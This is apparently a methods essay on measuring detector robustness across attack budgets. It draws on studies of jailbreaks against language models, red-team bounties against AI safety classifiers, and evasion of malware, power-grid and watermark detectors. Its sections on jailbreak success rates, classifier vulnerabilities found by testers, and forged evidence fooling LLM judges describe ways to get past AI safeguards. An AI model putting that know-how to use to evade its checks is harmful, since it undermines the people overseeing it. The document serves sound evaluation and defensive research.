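Papers that propose new attacks often allow each method as many attempts as its inventors did. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods under a shared limit on target calls, meaning responses generated by the model under attack. Each method had up to 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests, and stopped working on a request once an automated judge labelled a response harmful. The success rate at budget B is the share of requests for which the method got such a response within B calls.

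The methods' rankings changed with the budget. The table shows two of the methods: Best-of-N, which relies on repeated random sampling, and TAP, which uses a second language model to guide its search.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, 5 calls | Llama 3.1 8B, 100 calls | GPT-4o, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 54.5% |
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 85.0% |

On Llama, TAP is stronger at five calls and Best-of-N is stronger at 100, so the better attack depends on the budget. On GPT-4o, TAP is far ahead at 100 calls, so an evaluator choosing one attack for a new detector can't rely on a ranking from another target. All the models in this comparison are fairly old, and the change in ranking matters more than the rates.

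Counting only calls to the target model leaves out some of the attacker's effort. The most successful method, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average and needed only 3.9 target calls, but it made many calls to the attacker's own model before each one. None of the methods that rely on a language model kept both kinds of call low. He et al. therefore count attacker calls separately.

Others have proposed a single budget in floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), added up over the attacker's models, the target and the judge. He and colleagues object that nobody outside the company can count these for a commercial model, and that two attacks with equal computation can require very different numbers of calls to the target. Both objections are strong for online services but weaker for a malware author with her own copy of the scanner, because nobody else sees her queries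 and they are limited mainly by computing time.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed the response limit, in tests on the open model Vicuna with 50 harmful requests. A rewriting attack that could use up to 25 responses per request beat a one-response attack by 32 percentage points. When each attack could use at most five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five parallel ones in the second comparison, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

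Attempts, queries and effort can be compared on one scale by converting them to money, but this requires guesses about wages and fees. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success against one target is c/p. Averaging p over targets before dividing gives too low a cost, for the same reason that using an average p in the formula for k attempts gives too high a success rate. If p is zero for a target, the expected cost is infinite.

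### Succeeding once, every time, or with some setting

An attacker who wants one harmful answer needs only one success in k tries, while someone who wants an attack to reuse or sell needs it to work nearly every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success rises with k, while the chance that all k tries succeed is p^k, which falls. With p = 50% and ten tries, an attack succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time and succeeds all ten times only 0.1% of the time.

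Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the stricter rule to the judge's verdicts. They submitted each jailbreak to an automated judge up to ten times and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. It would have fallen to 66% if every jailbreak had the same 96% chance of being judged harmful each time, so most were probably clear cases and a few were borderline.

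Removing the randomness from the judge eliminated the decline, so the decline came from the judge and doesn't show that the attacks were unreliable. The exact sizes of these drops are also uncertain because the evaluation set had only ten prompts.

Judge errors are a bigger problem when one success in k attempts is enough. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, will count 63% of unbroken targets as broken after 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2, an older open model, each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times without a jailbreak. In their main test, with at most one response per request, none had succeeded. With 100 responses, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, and a stricter language-model judge counted 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Before plotting success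 against k, evaluators should have people read a sample of the successes that appear only at large k.

The attacker can also vary the settings of one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran one jailbreak method with 36 settings on 100 harmful requests. The union of the results is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded.

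| Target | Best setting | Average setting | Union of 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

They argue that papers should report the average across settings, the best single setting and the union of all settings, because the best setting overstates what a typical one achieves and understates what an attacker can achieve by trying them all. They are right, but the union allows 36 attempts per request, while the best setting allows only one. The study generated one response per request at each setting, so its results can't be used to separate the gain from varying the settings from the gain from trying more often. The average is also easy to shift, because adding useless settings lowers it without changing the attack.

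### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Human attackers search for weeks, share tricks and give up at different points, so an evaluator can't easily give each of them k attempts. When they tested Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues therefore divided what the testers found by the number of queries they sent. The researchers offered up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about dangerous weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

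| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

They divided by the number of queries because the systems received very different amounts of testing. The second and third systems have practically equal rates, although the second has a better raw count because it received less than half as many queries. They also left out users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since those people might have been using the free access for something other than attacks. Ordinary conversations would otherwise have inflated the denominator and made the systems look safer.

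At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The production system may well be better, but these counts are too small to establish that by themselves.

The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, testers got unmetered access, example questions with scoring guides and a new payment scheme, and four of the eight questions were new. Unmetered access may have lowered the rate by encouraging careless queries, while the scoring guides probably raised it by helping testers succeed. The systems also guarded different language models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this much affected the comparison of the first two.

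The effort behind each query also varies. The second and third systems no longer look equal when effort is measured in hours, because testers needed less time on average to find a vulnerability in the third (33 hours). Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system during an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. Nobody in the payment programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions for the third system, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A discovery rate measured with one group of testers may therefore not hold for more skilled attackers.

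It would also be a mistake to use 0.0051 per thousand as p in the k-attempt formula, because the queries before a discovery are a search. Once somebody finds an attack that works on most questions, the next query with it is likely to succeed.

### Attack-potential ratings

Evaluators of security products had to compare different kinds of effort long before language models existed. Under the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying such products, they rate an attack by adding points for five factors. The last column rates an imaginary attack.

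| Factor | Range of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Specialized: 4 |

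The total of 15 falls in the "moderate" class (14 to 19). The lower classes are "basic" (up to 9) and "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), and the higher ones are "high" (20 to 24) and "beyond high". If this is the easiest attack that works, the product resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential but not those with moderate potential.

Biometric testing combines these ratings with error rates. A tester makes several kinds of fake, such as printed photographs and silicone masks, and presents each kind to the detector many times. The standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines an error rate for each kind of fake and lets the tester report the highest rate among all kinds up to a given attack potential. One minus that rate is recall against the most successful kind of fake within the budget, so calculating it for each class of attack potential gives a curve of recall against attack potential.

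The scale is coarse, and experts set its point values by agreement. Replacing a layperson with an expert adds 6 points, about as much as extending the work from a day to two months (7 points), but the relative effect of expertise and time may be very different for a particular detector. He and colleagues object that a single computation budget hides which resource was scarce, and the same objection applies to adding up these factors. Evaluators who use the rating should publish the five scores along with the total.

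Evaluators of smart cards and biometric products often score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Evaluations of AI classifiers need the same distinction. The jailbreak of Anthropic's production system that took 30 hours to find might take the next person only minutes to use.

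## Running attacks strong enough to trust each point

Suppose a spammer can change up to ten words in each message, and the evaluator's attack gets 30 of 100 messages past the filter. At least 30 of the messages can then get through, and any of the other 70 might too, because the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. The filter's recall against the best attacker with the same ten-word limit is therefore at most 70%, and it could be zero.

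At every attack budget, measured recall is an upper bound on the detector's recall against the best possible attack. As long as the evaluator counts only evasions that still work as attacks, using a weaker attack can only overstate how strong the detector is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a good result may reflect a strong defence or a poor attack, and that standard tests can't distinguish the two. Comparisons between detectors are also less reliable, because the same attack may be close to the best possible against one detector and far from it against another.

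No practical check proves that an attack is the best possible, but several can expose a bad one.

### Attacking the detector itself

In a transferred attack, the evaluator tunes the altered samples on a substitute detector, as in the grey-box and black-box tests on car networks. This is a realistic test of an attacker who has no access to the target detector. If the attack fails, that may only be because the substitute and the target make different mistakes.

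Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, found a detector for which this made a very large difference. They used public data from a laboratory power system. In this data, 71% of the rows of measurements and logs come from cyberattacks, and the rest come from normal operation or natural disturbances. They compared six standard kinds of detector with two simulated quantum ones. One of the quantum detectors classifies a row by its similarity to rows in the training data, and computes that similarity (the kernel) with a simulated quantum circuit.

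For the main tests, they reduced each row to eight numbers and let the attacker change each number by up to half its standard deviation. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and normal rows. On these data, a detector that guesses at random in proportion to the two classes scores about 0.50, and one that labels every row an attack scores about 0.415.

With a neural network as the substitute, the transferred attack lowered the quantum-kernel detector's macro-F1 only from 0.56 to 0.52. A direct attack lowered it to 0.01, so almost every decision was wrong. The table shows the six detectors that received only transferred attacks in the study's common test. The middle column averages over ten versions of the substitute, so its figure for the quantum kernel differs slightly from 0.52. The last column gives the lowest result from any attack in the study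 within the same limit, including searches that queried the target for its scores about 600 times per row.

| Detector | No attack | Transferred attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary kernel | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| LightGBM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

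The quantum kernel does best under the transferred attack and worst under the strongest one. It also appears robust partly because its starting score is low. A detector that scores 0.56 without an attack can fall to random guessing and still keep 89% of its score.

Using substitutes that fitted the data better made the attack only slightly stronger. With two of these, the quantum kernel kept 74% and 70% of its macro-F1, compared with 2% under the direct attack. The last three detectors in the table combine many decision trees, so the usual direct attacks don't work on them because those attacks need a score that changes smoothly. Islam and Shihavuddin ran no attack designed for trees, so the true figures for those three may be lower.

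Transferred attacks are not always this weak. In the main experiment, the quantum kernel kept 89 percentage points more of its macro-F1 under the transferred attack than under the direct one. The gap was 56 points on data from a gas pipeline, but only 5 and 8 points on two simulated power grids. An evaluator can't know beforehand how large the gap will be for a new detector, so each detector needs to be tested with a direct attack as well as a transferred one.

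Even a direct attack can have the wrong objective. When the attack on the quantum kernel instead minimized a quantity related to similarity with the training data, macro-F1 stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 within the same limit. For a recall curve, the attack's objective should be to bring each sample's score below the frozen threshold, because that counts as an evasion.

An attack can also overlook part of the defence. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* tested PAD-SMA, an Android defence that combines a malware detector with a second detector trained to spot altered apps, and blocks an app if either detector flags it. With no limit on the number of changes, an attack that ignored the second detector fooled the malware detector every time but evaded the full defence in only 3.3% of cases, because the second detector caught the rest. An attack that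 took both detectors into account, also with no limit on changes, succeeded in 94.6% of cases.

### Recall and false alarms in the power-grid study

The power-grid attacks altered normal rows as well as malicious ones, so macro-F1 under attack reflects both missed attacks and extra false alarms. An attacker who is only trying to evade detection doesn't cause those extra false alarms.

Separating the two kinds of error shows that the transferred attack mainly caused false alarms in the three tree-based detectors and the ordinary kernel. It lowered the tree-based detectors' recall by only 3 to 8 percentage points and slightly raised the ordinary kernel's, but it made all four flag 98% to 100% of normal rows. Under a stronger search, the ordinary kernel's recall fell by only 4 points, but it flagged every normal row. The quantum kernel's recall fell from 68% to 1% under the same search.

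Across the detectors, the share of macro-F1 kept under the common test had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with recall under attack, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The macro-F1 ranking is therefore almost no help in identifying which detector still catches attacks.

The recall figures on their own still apply to an evader, since each row is scored independently. But the two kernel detectors and the three tree-based ones flagged 54% to 65% of normal rows before any attack. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors that used only eight numbers caught at most 4.1% of unaltered attacks, too few to make a recall curve worth drawing.

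Detectors that used all 128 measurements did better. At a 1% false-alarm budget, the random forest caught 66% of unaltered attacks and LightGBM caught 65%, though near-duplicate rows in the training and test data inflate these figures. A transferred attack cut the random forest's recall to about 1%, with an FPR of 0.5%. For LightGBM, XGBoost and logistic regression, the same attack raised the FPR from below 1.5% to between 92% and 94%. At a 5% budget, even the random forest flagged 80% of normal rows under attack. An attacker must be able to alter normal readings to cause these false alarms, but not to lower the random forest's recall, so the drop in recall is the result that matters for evasion.

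### Combining attacks and restarts

Different attacks often succeed on different samples. Suppose one attack gets 40 of 100 spam messages past a filter, another gets 35 past it, and 15 messages are counted in both totals. Together the attacks get 60 messages through, so recall is at most 40%. Reporting only the better attack would give a recall of 60%, and averaging the two would give 62.5%. The evaluator should therefore count a message as evaded if any attack within the budget gets it through.

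Relying on a single attack can also make the weaker of two defences look stronger. The next table gives the share of malicious apps that evaded two Android defences, with no limit on the number of changes to each app. AT-MaxMA is a malware detector trained on altered apps, and PAD-SMA is the two-part defence described above. The first column lists the attacks, all previously published except σ-binary, which the malware study introduced.

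| Attack | Evaded AT-MaxMA | Evaded PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (L1) | 32.8% | 69.1% |
| CW | 65.4% | 36.8% |
| Mimicry | 83.1% | 67.2% |
| PGD (L-infinity) | 84.1% | 75.5% |
| PGD (L2) | 91.8% | 79.9% |
| σ-zero | 92.6% | 79.6% |
| σ-binary | 96.6% | 94.6% |

An evaluator would conclude that AT-MaxMA is much harder to evade after running only the first attack, and the opposite after running only CW. The paper's obvious interest in showing that its own attack is the strongest matters less than it would for a claim about a defence, because anyone can confirm an evasion by running the detector on the altered sample.

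Small details of an attack can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. The detectors in this study use yes-or-no features, while several of the attacks produce fractions that the evaluator has to round. Changing only the rounding method raised CW's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8% to 37%.

Many attacks also start at a random point and can get stuck, so evaluators run them several times. In the power-grid study, the share of macro-F1 that LightGBM retained fell from 58% to 40% when measured by the worst of ten restarts instead of their average. For a second version of the quantum kernel, it fell from 51% to 25%. Both results come from transferred attacks.

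Counting an attack as successful if any restart succeeds is right for an attacker who has her own copy of the detector. Against a live system, each restart uses up some of her limited number of attempts or queries.

### Random changes as a control

An evaluator should also run a control that makes random changes of the same size as the attack's. If the attack changes ten chosen words, the control changes ten words at random. A useful attack should do clearly better than the control. If neither does much, the attack's search may not be working properly. If both evade the detector easily, the budget is probably so large that the attacker's skill hardly matters.

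Islam and Shihavuddin found the second problem on the simulated power grids. At their usual limit of half a standard deviation, random noise alone made most detectors flag nearly all normal rows, so they lowered the limit to a tenth of a standard deviation. At that limit, a search reduced the macro-F1 of every accurate detector to between 0.28 and 0.33, while noise of the same size left it between 0.35 and 0.91.

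A control can also contradict an attack's results on individual samples. The power-grid study included HopSkipJump, which uses only the detector's decisions to search for the smallest change that reverses each one. The median change it found was 3.4 standard deviations for the quantum kernel, against 0.01 to 0.88 for the standard detectors. In the control, random changes of at most 0.5 standard deviations reversed 45% of the quantum kernel's decisions, more than for any other detector, so the HopSkipJump result doesn't show that the quantum kernel is the hardest to evade.

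The researchers then compared the two results row by row. Of 67 rows that the quantum kernel had labelled attacks, random noise reversed the decision on 28 in at least two of three tries. For 22 to 27 of those 28 rows, HopSkipJump had wrongly placed the decision boundary more than 0.5 standard deviations away. With about 18 times as many queries, it still placed the boundary too far away for 18 to 22 of them. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their planned results and call it exploratory, so the sample may not show how often such errors occur, but the reversed decisions do prove that these estimates were wrong.

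The attack's starting point mattered as well. Over ten restarts with identical settings, HopSkipJump's median for the quantum kernel ranged from 0.57 to 4.99 standard deviations. The software library picked the starting points at random and gave users no way to set them, so two evaluators who each ran the test once could have published opposite conclusions.

### Removing the limit

Running an attack with no limit on changes is a good test of the attack algorithm. A spammer who could change every word, for example, could replace her message with a legitimate email that the filter accepts, though it would be useless as an advertisement. An unlimited attack should therefore evade almost any detector that accepts at least some benign samples, and if recall stays high, the attack has failed.

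PAD-SMA had appeared to pass this kind of test. According to *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, an earlier evaluation reported that the defence kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 attacks with no limit on changes. That figure should have cast doubt on the attacks. The paper's own evaluation used 10,000 yes-or-no features of Android apps and tuned its attacks to each defence. The table gives the share of malicious apps for which σ-binary found an evasion within each limit, along with each detector's FPR.

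| Detector | FPR | Up to 10 features | Up to 50 features | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended neural network | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

With ten features changed, σ-binary evaded PAD-SMA in 36.3% of cases, so the defence makes small changes less effective. PAD-SMA is much harder to evade than the undefended network but easier than AT-MaxMA at both 10 and 50 features.

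The paper concludes that PAD-SMA is slightly more robust than AT-MaxMA to very large changes, because its evasion rate is two percentage points lower when changes are unlimited. A better explanation is that the attack was still failing on a few apps. An attacker who may change any feature can give every malicious app the features of a benign app that the classifier accepts, so both evasion rates should be 100%. The difference could be real only if the test barred the attacker from changing some features.

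The three defended detectors in the table also flag between 2.1 and 3.3 times as many benign apps as the undefended network, which probably accounts for some of their advantage. A fair comparison would set all four detectors' thresholds to give the same false positive rate. In addition, σ-binary is a feature-space attack, so the rates for real malware may be lower.

### Why a worst-case curve cannot rise

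Recall against the best attacker can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. This holds even if the evaluator counts only attacks that still work after the change, because a spammer whose ten-word change ruins her message can use a five-word change instead.

If measured recall rises as the budget grows, on the same samples with the same detector and threshold, the attack has failed to use its budget. (With a detector whose answers are partly random, a small rise may be chance.)

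The next table gives clear examples from the direct attacks in the power-grid study. It shows macro-F1 for the two kernel detectors, calculated from the published results on 200 rows. The limits are in standard deviations, and each corrected value is the lowest macro-F1 found at or below that limit.

| Limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel, measured | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
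| Ordinary kernel, corrected | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Quantum kernel, measured | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Quantum kernel, corrected | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ordinary kernel seems to recover as the attack gets stronger because, at the larger limits, the attack pushed the rows so far from the training data that the detector gave almost all of them the same label, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.415. An attacker with a limit of 2 could have stopped at 0.2 and reduced the detector's macro-F1 to 0.16.

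In the study's main run, the ordinary kernel kept 69% of its macro-F1 when the researchers measured it only at the limit of 0.5, but 24% when they used the lowest result within that limit. Using the lowest result changed the figure by about 10 percentage points on the gas-pipeline data and 2 points on each simulated grid.

For a recall curve, the correction is

corrected recall at budget b = lowest recall measured at any budget up to b

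Carrying each sample's evasion over to every larger budget, as described earlier, often gives a tighter bound than the correction above. Suppose an attack gets messages 1, 2 and 3 of ten past the filter with a budget of five words, but only messages 4 and 5 with a budget of ten. Measured recall rises from 70% to 80%, which the correction lowers to 70%. But a spammer with ten words could use the five-word versions of the first three messages and the ten-word versions of the other two, so recall is at most 50%. In one of the power-grid experiments, choosing the best limit separately for each row lowered the ordinary kernel's macro-F1 from 0.14 to 0.10.

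Either correction gives a valid upper bound, but neither fixes the attack. A search that did worse with more freedom has probably missed other evasions too, so the evaluator should improve the search, rerun it, and publish the uncorrected points along with the corrected curve. A curve that never rises may also be much too high if the attack got stuck at every budget.

### Attacks that measure the whole curve

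Most attacks try to evade the detector within a fixed budget, so the evaluator has to run them again for each point on the recall curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that evades the detector on each sample. One run then gives the whole curve, which can't rise as the budget grows. The σ-binary attack works this way and measures the size of a change by the number of features changed.

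Comparing attacks fairly requires giving them equal computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a testing framework that counts how often an attack runs the classifier forwards to get an output or backwards to get a gradient (the direction in which to change the input). Every attack gets the same total. The framework also keeps the best change to the input that each attack finds, whereas many software libraries return only the last one.

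AttackBench ran 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. For each classifier, it took the lowest curve that all the attacks together could produce and scored each attack by the area between that curve and the attack's own. A score of 100% means the attack matched the combined result at every budget.

Only a few attacks did consistently well, and the software mattered as much as the method. On one set of small photographs, an attack called APGD scored 90.9% with one library's version and 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the quantity the attack optimizes. An evaluation that names its attack but not the software and settings therefore omits details that can greatly change the result.

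Scionis and colleagues then combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles with a fixed total number of queries. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries where they lower the curves most per query. They built ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with a small ensemble and extend it later without losing any work.

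They chose the ensembles on 17 defended image classifiers and tested them on 13 others. They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that tests one budget at a time. With 12,000 queries, the new ensembles came at least as close as AutoAttack to the lowest known curve on all 13 classifiers under an L1 limit, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity.

Some of these wins are tiny. Under L-infinity, no test classifier's score improved by a full percentage point, though one improved by almost five points under L2. The comparison may also favour the new ensembles a little, because their member attacks helped define the lowest known curve and the researchers had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten budgets.

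The case for measuring the whole curve is stronger than the case for using any particular ensemble of attacks. When Scionis and colleagues changed AutoAttack's L2 budget from its usual value, 17 of the 20 defences for small photographs moved at least five places in the ranking.

These ensembles use gradients and treat images as lists of continuous numbers, so evaluators would have to assemble a different set of attacks for detectors that are tree-based or that read text or yes-or-no features. They can still keep the smallest successful change that any attack finds for each sample, and give each attack a stated amount of computation.

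Scores of this kind depend on which attacks are compared. In the Android study, the best of the six older attacks evaded PAD-SMA in 79.9% of cases with no limit on changes. That attack would have looked close to the best possible if the comparison had included only those six, but σ-binary's evasion rate was almost 15 percentage points higher.

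## Defining high evasion so that studies can be compared

The evaluator has to choose the level of recall at which evasion counts as high, because a recall curve doesn't mark one. The crossing point is the smallest attack budget at which recall falls to that level. The high-evasion regime is the range of budgets over which recall stays at or below the level. On a corrected curve, which never rises, the regime runs from the crossing point to the end of the sweep.

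The choice of level can decide the conclusion. In the earlier sweep of a spam filter, recall was 90% with no words changed, 74% at 12 words, 45% at 14, 31% at 20, 12% at 40 and 11% at 60. If the filter's FPR is 1%, four plausible levels give these crossing points:

| Level | Recall at that level | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 50% | 13 or 14 words |
| Half of clean recall | 45% | 13 or 14 words |
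| Fixed at 10% | 10% | Not reached by 60 words |
| No-information line | 1% | Not reached by 60 words |

A spammer who changes 20 words has achieved high evasion by the first two definitions but not by the last two.

### What each level tells an operator

At 50% recall, a detector misses half of the attacks that still work, and at 10% it misses nine in ten. A fixed recall level therefore corresponds to the same share of missed attacks whether the detector started at 99% or 70%.

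However, 50% is far too low a level for an operator who cannot afford a single success. If attempts are independent, keeping the chance of at least one success in k attempts down to q requires

recall ≥ (1 − q)^(1/k)

Suppose an operator will accept at most a 10% chance that any of ten independent attack attempts evades the classifier. Recall then has to be at least 98.95%, so this operator should treat anything below about 99% as high evasion.

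A threshold of half of clean recall measures evasion relative to what the detector caught before the attack. A detector reaches it when the attack success rate, counted only on samples caught beforehand, is 50%. The threshold is useful for comparing attacks on one detector, but it makes weak detectors look better than they are. A detector with a clean recall of 20% doesn't reach it until recall falls to 10%, while one with a clean recall of 98% reaches it at 49%. If the first reaches it at an attack strength of 15 words and the second at 12, the first looks harder to evade, although it never caught more than a fifth of the attacks.

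These two levels are easy to confuse in published results. Cinà and colleagues point out that some papers report the success rate at one budget, while others report the median size of the change needed to evade. If the median covers all attack samples, counting those the detector already missed as zero, it is the crossing point at a recall of 50%. If it covers only the samples the detector caught before they were changed, it is the crossing point at half of clean recall. For a detector with a clean recall of 60%, the first median marks a recall of 50% and the second 30%.

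On the no-information line, recall equals FPR. Setting R = F in the formula for precision gives π, the base rate, so an item that raises an alarm is no more likely to be an attack than an item picked at random. More generally, an alarm multiplies the odds that an item is an attack by R/F. With an FPR of 1%, that factor is 50 at a recall of 50%, 10 at a recall of 10%, and 1 at a recall of 1%, which is on the line.

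A detector whose recall equals its false positive rate (FPR) does no better than random flagging, so it is useless to any operator. A detector with higher recall than that may still be nearly useless. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector that catches 1% of attacks does ten times better than random flagging but misses 99% of them. An evaluator should therefore compare recall with a fixed level, such as 10%, as well as with the FPR. The fixed level is not enough by itself because a detector with a high FPR can become no better than random flagging before its recall falls that far. The Cisco scanner with an FPR of 16.3% would reach that point when its recall fell to 16.3%.

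### Crossing points in a watermark benchmark

*WAVES* (An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, 2024) used crossing points to compare attacks on image watermarks. These watermarks are invisible signals that let a detector recognize AI-generated images. The attacker tries to destroy the signal without spoiling the picture. Recall is the share of watermarked images that the detector still recognizes, at an FPR of 0.1% on unwatermarked images.

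The benchmark includes 26 attacks, from blurring and rotation to changes computed with neural networks. The attacks' settings have no common unit, so An and colleagues plotted recall against the image quality lost. They combined eight quality measures into one score by rescaling each measure so that the 10th percentile of all attacked images became 0.1 and the 90th became 0.9, and averaging the results. For each attack, they read off the quality lost when recall falls to 95% and to 70%. An attack is stronger if it reaches these levels with less quality loss.

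The table shows five of the results. Tree-Ring and StegaStamp are two of the three watermarks tested, and average recall covers all tested strengths.

| Watermark | Attack | Quality lost at 95% recall | Quality lost at 70% recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | Changes computed on a substitute detector | Already below 95% at the weakest setting | 0.10 | 49% |
| Tree-Ring | Rotation | 0.46 | 0.52 | 38% |
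| StegaStamp | Regeneration with another image model | 0.33 | Not reached | 94% |
| StegaStamp | Rotation | 0.42 | 0.50 | 36% |
| StegaStamp | Erasing part of the image | Not reached | Not reached | 100% |

Against StegaStamp, regeneration ties for first in the benchmark's ranking and rotation is fifth, because the benchmark compares attacks at 95% recall first. But regeneration never brought recall down to 70%, while rotation cut it to 36% on average. A ranking based on high evasion would put rotation well ahead.

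An and colleagues chose the two levels after plotting the curves, so that most curves would cross them. For the harder task of tracing an image to one of a million users, they used 70% and 40%. This is a sensible way to rank attacks within one study, but it doesn't produce a pass mark, because different attacks could lead to different levels. The quality scale has the same limitation because its percentiles come from one collection of attacked images. A loss of 0.5 in another study means the same thing only if that study reuses the benchmark's reference points.

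When a curve never crosses a level, the benchmark records "inf" if recall was above the level at every tested strength and "-inf" if it was below. The "-inf" label arises because the sweeps don't include unaltered images. Tree-Ring's recall stayed above 99% under several mild attacks, so its crossing point under the substitute-detector attack almost certainly lies between no change and the weakest change tested. A sweep that started at zero would have recorded that range.

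"Inf" can also hide how much quality loss the evaluator tested. Erasing parts of the image and one other substitute-detector attack both get "inf" against Tree-Ring at both levels, but erasing caused an average quality loss of 0.49 and the other attack only 0.05. The erasing result is fairly good evidence that the watermark survives erasing, whereas the other result may only mean that the changes were small or that the attack was poor. An entry such as "not reached by 0.49" would distinguish the two results.

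### Half-rise breakpoints and normalised area

An evaluator can also derive the level for each curve from the curve itself. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* does this for programs that judge whether a security test has found a real weakness. The vertical axis shows how often forged evidence made such a program confirm a weakness that isn't there, so the curve rises with the budget instead of falling.

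The half-rise breakpoint is the smallest budget at which the curve has climbed halfway from its lowest value to its highest. For recall, which falls, it becomes

breakpoint = smallest budget at which recall ≤ (highest recall + lowest recall) / 2

If recall eventually falls to zero, this is the same as the crossing point at half of clean recall.

The study measured a fixed rule and eight language models on 147 cases at 13 budgets, where the budget is again the share of the document that the attacker may write. Neither the rule nor any model had confirmed any of these cases before the attack, so every curve starts at zero. The table shows the rule and three of the models.

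| Program | Highest forged share | Half of that | Breakpoint | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 50% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45% | 22% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 42% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22% | 11% | 60% | 0.09 |

Studies should report a breakpoint together with the curve's highest and lowest values, because a breakpoint shows where the curve is steep but not how much damage the attacker does there. Judged by breakpoint alone, Gemma is far easier to fool than Llama, but the forged share at Gemma's breakpoint is only 22%, and the attacker eventually fooled Llama almost twice as often as Gemma.

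Every curve that isn't perfectly flat has a halfway point, even if only one or two samples changed. The study therefore gives no breakpoint unless the rise exceeds

max(0.05, 2√(F̄(1 − F̄)/n), 2/n)

where F̄ is the average forged share and n the number of cases. With 147 cases and an average of 50%, the curve has to rise by more than 8 percentage points. One model's curve rose by 0.9 points, and the study classed it as flat. It also calls a curve a cliff if the middle 80% of the rise happens within a quarter of the budget range, and gradual otherwise. If that part of the rise falls inside one wide gap between tested budgets, the label is "unresolved". Evaluators who draw recall curves could usefully copy that last label.

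Normalised area is the area under the curve divided by the width of the budget range, which gives the curve's average height. For recall, the area up to budget B equals the average of the smallest budgets the samples need to evade detection, with any value above B counted as B. The five spam messages that needed 0, 3, 5, 8 and 20 changed words needed 7.2 on average, and dividing by a range of 20 gives a normalised area of 0.36.

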